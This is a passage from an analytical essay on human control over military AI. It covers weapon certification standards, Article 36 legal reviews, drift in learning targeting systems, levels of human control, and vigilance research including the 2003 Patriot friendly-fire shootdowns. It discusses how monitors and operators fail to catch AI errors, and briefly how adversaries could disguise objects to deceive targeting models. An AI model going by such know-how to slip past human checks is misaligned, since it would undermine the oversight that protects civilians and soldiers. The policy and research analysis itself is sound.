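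She distrusts human control in the moment partly because of an accident in 1994. Two US F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. People had approved every step, and an investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

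For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings would require proof that a weapon identifies targets and responds to surprises significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and that it follows the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever met that standard, she thinks armed forces would have a duty to use it. Some critics would still object on grounds of human dignity and responsibility. She would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the military services that buy from them, and end the US policy of shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

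This standard is demanding, and Cummings concedes that nobody knew how to apply it. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something. In one of her examples, image software misidentified a school bus lying on its side. Computer vision has improved since 2019, so her examples are poor evidence about current systems. Her proposal would have permitted Tomahawks against well-mapped buildings but ruled out most weapons that search for moving targets. It is stricter than Directive 3000.09, since Horowitz describes no requirement in the directive that a weapon outperform people.

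Comparing a machine with a person working alone can also be the wrong test. If the machine errs 5% of the time and the person errs 8% of the time, the machine passes Cummings's test. But in the earlier example, a machine with that error rate and attentive operators together err only 1.95% of the time, so certification could approve a weapon that does worse than the human–machine team it replaces. The better comparison is with the best arrangement available in the circumstances, which may well be the machine alone if the enemy is jamming the link.

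### The speed argument

Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, according to Cummings. Deciding whether to shoot takes longer. If four missiles will hit a ship in 20 seconds and one operator needs five seconds to check each, the operator approves the fourth shot as the fourth missile arrives. Requiring approval for each shot would probably lose the ship without improving anyone's judgement.

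Armed forces have accepted this reasoning for decades in air and missile defence. Horowitz reports that Phalanx has protected Navy ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, but Patriot has a record of firing on friendly forces, so defensive automation can also kill the wrong people.

The argument from speed is much weaker for most attacks on the ground. An analyst examining a building rarely has a 20-second deadline. The pressure usually comes from a commander who wants to act before the enemy does. This can be a good reason to hurry, because a rocket launcher may be gone in ten minutes. But the force may get another chance to attack the launcher, whereas a ship that fails to stop a missile may sink. Anyone who uses speed to justify removing a human approval should therefore say what the force would lose by waiting in that kind of attack. Even if people do not need to approve every shot,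 they may still need to monitor the results.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military has extended the speed argument to targeting in general. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News saw the unclassified but unpublished document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

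The document also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies don't autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine. It goes further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a human in the loop, but it leaves open which decisions are "critical". If an AI system picks 20 candidates from 5,000 and a person approves each of the 20, the official could truthfully say that a person made the decisions,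 although the software excluded the other 4,980.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described an interoperable network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A network of them could make it harder to tell where human judgement enters a decision, because one agent's output becomes another's input before any person sees it.

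The doctrine's formula doesn't fit neatly with control before use either, because if AI initiates the action and people monitor it, the arrangement needs alert monitors afterwards as well as good rules beforehand. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, came closer to the position. AP reported that he told a conference he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend". The AI company Anthropic, whose tools the Pentagon used in its Iran operations, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

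On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, complaining that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The near-term milestones it describes concern guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, powers to buy equipment, and the choice of a commander. If people are to exercise control mainly before use, the command will have to ensure that testers and lawyers can keep up with purchases.

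### An Article 36 review, step by step

Outside the United States, the main legal basis for control before use is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains how this review works for AI.

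The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it, and continues through development, acquisition and adoption. An early review can be light, but the review during development should be more thorough. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's or another state's. If the earlier reviews went well, the review before the weapon enters service may be brief.

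Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, but Buchan thinks the main steps are fairly obvious:

1. The reviewers ask whether the article applies, meaning whether they have a new weapon, means or method of warfare in front of them. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which suggest people and buildings to attack, even though humans make the final decision. Navigation software wouldn't count.
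2. They look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts this kind of weapon, as some treaties do.
3. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and leave aside possible misuse. They have to check all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, which may matter for mass surveillance software.
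4. If the weapon would be lawful only in some circumstances, they attach conditions. For example, they could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

An Article 36 review can help commanders most when it finds that a weapon is lawful in some circumstances but not others. Reviewers can't settle in advance whether an attack is proportionate, because that depends on facts only the commander will have, but they can explain what makes compliance harder. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers can give commanders a checklist of conditions to confirm before sending the vehicle out.

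Buchan treats Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, the same way. The system carries an obvious risk of excessive civilian harm, so he thinks a review must require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. Reviewers should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller weapon. A review done before use can therefore create duties that apply during it. If experts can't show that an AI system is predictable, explainable and secure, he would let reviewers confine it to defence or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout its deployment. If such measures wouldn't work, the state can't lawfully field the system.

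Practice falls well short of this. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous they are. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol but do reviews as a matter of policy. The American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems. By Buchan's reasoning, the Maven targeting software would probably be a means of warfare, so a party to the protocol would have to review it, while the United States might not.

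The Pentagon is also trying to make reviews faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026, under which lawyers should review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. The department's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says "generally within 10 days". Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had then issued a corrected copy, so the final wording may differ.

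Ten days may be enough to review a simple interceptor with a full set of test results, but it seems short for a system that identifies targets with a neural network, where the reviewers may first have to work out what the results mean. Under the memo, officials must also treat delay as an operational risk and explain every refusal in writing. These rules make sense when drones are attacking a base, but they make refusing a system more work than approving it at the stage where people are supposed to exercise control.

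### When a learning system needs a new review

A learning system can change after reviewers have approved it. Buchan argues that an existing weapon counts as "new", and needs another review, when it undergoes a material change. An example is modifying software that passively defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue attackers into theirs, whereas making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be material. A change in the state's legal obligations also calls for a new review, but Buchan sees no duty to keep reviewing between such changes. By contrast, Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

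Buchan's rule works well when somebody decides to change the weapon, because an engineer who adds a function knows about it and can consult the lawyers. But a system that learns in use may change without anyone deciding to change it. Buchan warns that such systems can develop new behaviour throughout their life, which limits what even thorough testing can establish.

The changes may also be too small to notice one at a time. Suppose a targeting model adjusts itself every night, and its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. No single adjustment looks material, but after 40 weeks the error rate has gone from 5% to 9%. The reviewers would need to compare the current model with the one they approved, even when nothing seems to have happened.

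An armed force can avoid much of this by freezing the model before deployment and training it only in the laboratory. Each new version then has a date and its own test results, and a reviewer can decide whether the change is material. However, the model adapts more slowly. If the enemy introduces a new decoy the week after a release, the frozen model will keep mistaking it for a real target until the next release.

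If the force does want the system to learn in the field, reviewers could approve limits in advance. They might require a new review whenever the model's accuracy on a fixed set of test images moves by more than one percentage point. Someone would then have to monitor the system by running that test regularly for as long as it is in use. So Buchan's rule spares the lawyers constant work, but a learning system would still need constant monitoring by other people. This also narrows his disagreement with Australia, since technicians could monitor the system every week and call in the lawyers perhaps twice a year.

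Buchan's rule is less suited to changes in the operators. If analysts stop opening the source video before they approve a label, the weapon stays the same. The change might count as a new method of warfare, but Buchan limits methods to the broad way a force uses a weapon and excludes its members' specific procedures. A fall in the catch rate would therefore probably never trigger a review.

In Buchan's article, a material change obliges the state to look again, while the counter-drone memo uses similar words to restrict repeat reviews. According to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services may redo the safety review of a weapon in the same set-up and role only if the weapon has changed materially in a way that adds risk. The rule prevents pointless duplication, but a safety officer who only suspects drift might need the review to find out whether the weapon has changed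 materially.

### Will use resemble the tests?

Control before use depends on the weapon behaving in war roughly as it did in tests. Buchan gives several reasons to doubt this. Developers often can't explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may be incomplete, biased or artificial. An enemy can also tamper with the system or alter how things look to it, for instance by making a school bus resemble a military transport. US Senator Gallego (2026) has asked the Pentagon how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will deliberately provoke friendly fire or civilian harm.

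Supporters reply that a narrow operating envelope makes the assumption true, because testers only have to show that a weapon works in the conditions where commanders are allowed to use it. Take a hypothetical version of Buchan's vehicle that errs 1% of the time in good weather and 15% in bad. If 90% of the tests took place in good weather, the average error rate in testing would be 2.4%, but in a campaign with bad weather half the time, it would be 8%. If the reviewers allow the vehicle out only in good weather, the error rate is 1% however often the weather is bad.

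Narrow limits on a weapon's use also make thorough testing practical. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without an error. To be that confident for every combination of five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of target, they need 60 sets of trials, or about 18,000 trials in all. Restricting the weapon to one kind of target on one kind of terrain in two kinds of weather cuts the total to about 600.

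The reply is convincing for some weapons. A gun that defends a ship against missiles in open water encounters a limited range of objects, and aiming a Tomahawk at a mapped building involves little interpretation. Someone or something still has to confirm that conditions are inside the envelope when the weapon is used. This could be a commander with a checklist or software that prevents firing outside a set area.

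The case for placing human control before use is less convincing when the enemy can change conditions inside the approved envelope. Reviewers can rule out use in rain because they know that rain causes errors, but they can't anticipate every decoy an enemy might invent. An enemy who learns the limits of the envelope will look for weaknesses inside them. Narrowing the envelope also makes the weapon less useful. A commander who may use his best weapon only in good weather will be tempted to treat doubtful weather as good, or to ask for wider limits before the testers have finished.

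The reply has a further problem for decision-support systems, because operators can change while every listed condition stays the same. Reviewers could limit an analyst to 20 labels an hour, require regular breaks and specify how much training he needs, but he might still check less carefully in his sixth month than in his first. An envelope could include an expiry date, so that approval of the whole targeting cell lapsed after, say, three months unless a new test showed that its catch rate had not fallen. This would be sensible, but it would also introduce much of what supporters of continuous oversight want.

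In addition to tests, the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which autonomous weapons to buy in quantity and which to drop. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, promised in a letter of 19 October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat can reveal failures that a test range would miss. But a drone can outperform its rivals by destroying many targets cheaply, and unless somebody checks afterwards what it hit, hitting the wrong targets won't count against it.

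## The case for human judgement in each attack

Checking afterwards what a drone hit may improve the next purchase, but it comes too late for anyone the drone hit by mistake. Some critics of military AI therefore want a person to judge each attack before it happens, or at least while there is still time to stop it. Reviewers who approve a weapon know nothing about the particular truck it may later target, and overseers who track its error rate learn about that truck only after the attack.

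Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that the British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapon reviews, has argued since 2013 that the law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The case for this requirement rests on the law of war, responsibility and human dignity. These grounds need separate treatment because better machines would weaken some much more than others.

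### Judging this target at this moment

In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader on a census patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men turned out to be a bridegroom's brothers, shooting to celebrate his wedding. Military Times reports that on 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, opened a hearing on military AI with this story.

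The law of war requires attackers to make judgements of this kind. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The relevant facts can change within minutes. Soldiers who followed a rule allowing them to shoot at men firing a machine gun from a car would have killed the brothers, though the rule might have seemed reasonable before the patrol.

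Amoroso and Tamburrini add that AI systems can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice, so a person should serve as a fail-safe. Their evidence is as dated as Cummings's. But a person who makes more mistakes than the software overall can still catch some of its mistakes, as long as the two tend to err in different cases.

It is less clear that the law requires a human to make these judgements. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, concede that it is hard to find a rule in the law of war that explicitly demands human control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, can easily imagine software doing better than people at telling fighters from civilians and at key parts of the proportionality assessment. If that happened, and human checks added nothing, concern for obeying the law would favour leaving the judgement to the software.

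### Someone who understood and chose

To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to prove intent or knowledge. If a weapon selects its own target, the commander can say he didn't expect that choice, the programmers can say they couldn't foresee every battlefield, and the reviewers can say they only approved the type of weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that nobody would be criminally liable for an act that would have been a crime if a person had decided on it. If a person had to understand the target and choose to attack it, that person could be held liable.

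DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks investigators can trace responsibility along the whole chain. In his example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat at a precise location, and it kills a civilian. If the description was wrong or too broad, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the colours apart and the commander didn't know, the fault may lie with those who trained the operators. This is a sensible way to find who made the mistake, provided somebody kept records. But careless design is usually not a war crime, so the gap in criminal law remains.

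Adding a person who doesn't understand the system can also lead to the wrong people being blamed. DiNapoli recounts how the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Navy investigators blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. An analyst who approves targets without knowing why the software picked them could likewise be blamed for errors that the system's design made more likely.

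### A human decision to kill

Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that a machine should not decide to kill people, because its victims have no chance to appeal to the humanity they would share with a human attacker. The argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and it doesn't depend on how often the machine is right.

One reply is that people did decide, because they built and launched the weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, take this reply seriously. If programmers make a weapon attack only lawful targets, it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire at coordinates sent from a distant headquarters.

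They answer that the soldier can still decide not to fire, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man in that state seemed less like a "Fascist" than a fellow creature. Better software might also have avoided the mistake that Ellison avoided, but a weapon that attacks every lawful target would have shot the man Orwell spared, even if it followed the rules better than any soldier.

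Shany and Shereshevsky see this freedom as part of human dignity, both for the soldier, who remains more than a cog, and for the target, who can still hope to be spared. Even mercy shown on a whim would count, so they don't have to show that soldiers' compassion outweighs their anger and cruelty. They also worry that the scale of war could grow, because armies now use only some of the force the law allows, while autonomous weapons might use all of it, all the time.

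They accept that machines could reduce harm enough to outweigh their argument. They also accept that a machine designed to hold back as people do would weaken it, although the machine's restraint would still follow a script. They would require states to show a large improvement in legal compliance before using autonomous weapons, ideally in an Article 36 review.

It's unclear how large the improvement would have to be. Suppose that over 1,000 engagements, human crews would wrongly kill 30 civilians and spare 15 enemy soldiers, while a machine would wrongly kill 10 civilians and spare no soldiers. With the machine, 20 fewer civilians and 15 more soldiers would die. Anyone who still prefers the human crews has to value the freedom to choose very highly for its own sake.

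Shany and Shereshevsky don't extend the argument to decision-support systems, because the user keeps the formal power to refuse. So the targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" would pass their test, though he would probably fail one based on responsibility. They leave open whether people can adequately check such software. The argument that holds up best as machines improve therefore applies little to Maven and similar systems, which armed forces already use widely.

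### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't want the same rule for every weapon. They think the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, is too permissive for weapons that search for targets after launch. Requiring a person to choose every target, on the other hand, would ban missile defences whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

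| Level | Division of work | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people already chose in planning; places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive systems |
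| L5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals set beforehand | Nowhere, unless limits on area and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets |

L1 and L2 are the default. States could agree internationally on exceptions, written as "if–then" rules. The "if" part would describe what the weapon does, what it attacks, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would state the level of control.

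A gun that defends a base against incoming rockets is purely defensive, fires at targets with nobody aboard, and doesn't roam in search of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept L4 for such a gun, with an operator who watches and can veto. They acknowledge that some attacks may come too fast even for that, and suggest a special regime for them. For example, a display could colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles, to alert the operator to anything unusual. In practice, this regime nearly gives up human judgement on each shot, which is tolerable mainly because destroying a rocket rarely kills anyone. Patriot's record of firing on friendly forces suggests that the exception shouldn't cover crewed aircraft.

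A drone might circle over a town looking for trucks carrying rocket launchers. It is on the offensive, nobody knows its targets in advance, and there are civilians everywhere. Its behaviour is also harder to predict because it loiters, and the streets may look quite different an hour after launch. These conditions point to L1 or L2. The software could show the operator three suspicious trucks, and she would decide which of them to attack, if any. It would not be enough for her to approve a single truck that the software had picked, presumably because being asked about only one makes it easier to say yes without looking for alternatives.

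The scheme also separates weapons that look alike. Several missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves count as L1, because a person chose that line of tanks. A missile that searches a designated box for anything that looks like a tank does not count as L1. Britain's Brimstone missile originally worked only in an autonomous mode, which didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that lets a person select the target with a laser. The Ukrainian three-drone mission, as the officer described it, would probably count as L5 and be forbidden. Pasika's operator would be at L1 because he identifies the targets himself.

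The levels still describe a formal division of work, so an operator at L2 could accept the first suggestion every time. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by requiring operator training and software that can explain its suggestions in terms people understand. They admitted in 2019 that most neural networks could not give such explanations. Their exceptions also need international agreement, and major military powers, including the United States, have opposed a binding requirement of human control.

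### A looser standard for the Pentagon

DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for all AI in targeting. That would include software that nominates targets, which Directive 3000.09 covers only if it is part of a weapon. Like Horowitz, he would drop the language of loops. He objects that a "human in the loop" may be someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

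He considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does. People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control of one kind requires more of another. The United States has repeatedly rejected "human control" as an international standard, preferring to say that machines should carry out commanders' intentions. DiNapoli replies that commanders can ensure this only by controlling the machines, and that the Pentagon already controls them in practice.

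DiNapoli's standard doesn't require a human decision in every attack. A person supervising a swarm of drones may be unable to follow each one, but she can correct the swarm when she learns that some of them acted against her intentions. He compares her to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control each kernel but can stop the machine when the popcorn starts to burn. His standard is far from Amoroso and Tamburrini's, because a drone acting against her intentions may already have killed somebody by the time she corrects the swarm.

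DiNapoli's best example supports a stricter standard than his own. In it, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded city. They turn into a quieter street, and in another block they will reach a clearing with no civilians. The drone fires before they get there, killing the fighters and several bystanders. DiNapoli thinks the strike could be lawful but that a human might have waited. A stricter lawyer might answer that waiting was a feasible precaution the drone should have taken. Programmers could add a rule to wait whenever a clearing lies ahead, but they would have to think of it beforehand, while a person watching the street could notice the clearing without a rule.

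### A single strike or the average

Supporters of continuous oversight can accept a team that is wrong 1.95% of the time if no better arrangement exists. Supporters of judgement in each attack hold that a good average cannot justify a strike that someone should have recognised as wrong. A commander who has reason to believe there are children in a truck can't defend attacking it by pointing out that the software is right 98% of the time.

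The average error rate may also be a poor guide to a particular attack. Suppose a team makes 9,500 decisions in open country and gets 1% wrong, and makes 500 near markets and schools and gets 20% wrong. It makes 95 errors in the first setting and 100 in the second, for an overall error rate of 1.95%. An analyst looking at a truck beside a market should worry about the 20%, and about anything unusual in the picture. Overseers could help him by breaking down their figures by setting, but someone would still have to decide whether to attack this truck.

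However, someone who judges single cases can't easily see a trend. An analyst who approves 50 targets a week would be unlikely to notice the error rate rising from 2% to 4%, since that means one more error a week, and he may never learn which approvals were wrong. For most systems, then, an armed force could sensibly have one person judge each attack and another follow the results.

The two views conflict when human judgement makes the overall results worse. Suppose a machine alone would make 100 wrongful strikes and a machine with human approval would make 195. Someone who cares only about the average would remove the approval, and so would someone concerned with legal compliance, if the figures were reliable. Supporters who appeal to dignity could keep the approval, but they would have to accept 95 more wrongful strikes.

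### What witnesses told Congress

At the September hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

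Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up an attack, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone really exercised judgement. She proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, which is a question about overall performance.

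A strike in Iran shows why a recorded approval is weak evidence that someone checked the target properly. On the first day of the 2026 war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died. US military investigators said American forces had probably fired the missile. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but it had been open for years and had a website. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings when the Commission met. A careful person with current information might well have stopped the strike, but a person relying on an old target file could have approved it in good faith, whether or not AI was involved.

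Human judgement also operates within rules that other people have set. Feldstein pointed out that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that limit. The analyst who approves its suggestions also works within it. Requiring a person to decide on each attack can do little to correct a limit that is too permissive.

### Fewer and slower decisions

The main objection to this position is that approval becomes a formality under time pressure, and there is evidence that this happens. An analyst with 240 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, he can do only 40, so he either skips most of the checking or falls behind. On this view, requiring a person's approval adds no real judgement, and the signature may falsely reassure a commander.

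Supporters reply that the armed force should then make fewer decisions, more slowly. If proper checks limit the analyst to 40 targets a shift, the cell should receive only 40 or hire more analysts. Amoroso and Tamburrini count it as an advantage that their scheme ties the pace of attacks to human thinking and reaction times, except in some kinds of defence. They fear that autonomous weapons would otherwise speed up war beyond what people can manage.

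Extra staff may be affordable. Handling all 240 targets properly would take six analysts instead of one. A cell of 20 that grew in proportion would have 120 people, still far fewer than the 2,000 or more in the Iraq war cell that one Maven unit reportedly matched. But hiring takes time, and a force that waits will leave some lawful targets alone, including launchers that may fire again. An enemy who doesn't wait could gain an advantage. DiNapoli answers that one could use this argument against any restraint in war. He is right, but as with the speed argument, what the force would lose by waiting in a particular case still matters.

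Twelve minutes also won't help an analyst who can see only what the software shows him. DiNapoli says that a person can control a system without repeating all its work, as a conductor leads an orchestra without playing every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, and the analyst needs a similar way to notice the software's mistakes, such as the original video or a second source of intelligence. He also needs a commander who accepts his refusal.

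## Can people monitor machines reliably?

Even with good evidence, an analyst still has to notice when the software is wrong. All three positions on oversight depend on somebody noticing, but they require different kinds of attention. If each attack requires human judgement, a person checks every output before acting on it. Control before use often leaves a crew watching a machine that runs by itself, in case something rare goes wrong. Continuous oversight relies mainly on people who read trends across many decisions to see whether the team's performance has changed.

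Psychologists have studied checking and watching for decades, with mostly discouraging results. They have much less to say about reading trends.

### Watching for a rare failure

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrol tended to miss contacts late in a watch. In a study published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated their job in the laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times each half-hour. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session.

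Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. On one account, sustaining attention is hard mental work, and it tires people. On another, people learn that signals are rare and become less willing to believe they have seen one.

Bainbridge used Mackworth's result in "Ironies of Automation", an essay about industrial plants and aircraft rather than an experiment. Besides the loss of practice, she described a problem that even a fresh and skilled operator would have. Engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to make sure it decides correctly. The operator therefore probably cannot check the decisions in the time available, and in practice can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

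In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how automation with constant reliability affects the people monitoring it. Non-pilots in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People probably shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it, which is sensible until the automation fails. When the gauges were their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures.

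Later studies found the same pattern, according to a 2016 review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). People made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These experiments may overestimate how well people monitor machines, because experimenters need failures to happen often enough to measure, while a good weapon system might go months without one.

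### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Several official inquiries established the main facts, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, cautions that there is often too little data to identify the exact causes.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's radar display wrongly identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the coded radio query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they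 fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, killing both men on the Tornado.

The RAF inquiry found eight contributory factors. Patriot's software used broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types used worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

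After that, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how their solution failed. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries would fire automatically once a launcher was ready. One battery fired, and its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and locked onto the F/A-18 instead.

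An Army board recommended a reprimand for this officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

Poor vigilance seems to explain the shootdowns only partly, although the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre saw them as a vigilance problem and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track, queried it and followed their rules. A more alert crew with the same information and training might well have fired too. In the F/A-18 case, the officer lost track of what the machine would do with his order. That is closer to the problem of understanding that Bainbridge described than to missing a double step on a dial.

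Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), reviews how the Army had fitted the system to its users and blames decisions made years before the war. Developers automated what they could without working out which jobs remained for the operators or whether people could do them. Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in 1991 then encouraged users to trust it without question. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them mainly in "rote drills", as its own inquiry complained.

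The Army said in a 2003 briefing that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, so automation may not have been the main cause, although the atrophy resembles the loss of practice Bainbridge described.

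Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the campaign, so the rate per flight was about one in 20,000. Friendly shootdowns were so rare that a crew would find it hard to learn from experience. About 60 batteries were deployed for 30 days, which makes two shootdowns in 1,800 battery-days. A single battery could expect one every 900 days, or about two and a half years of continuous war.

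### Checking each output

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this kind of checking in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each had to identify the aircraft in ten pictures as friendly or hostile, with ten or seven seconds per picture. After answering, most participants received advice from what they believed to be an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

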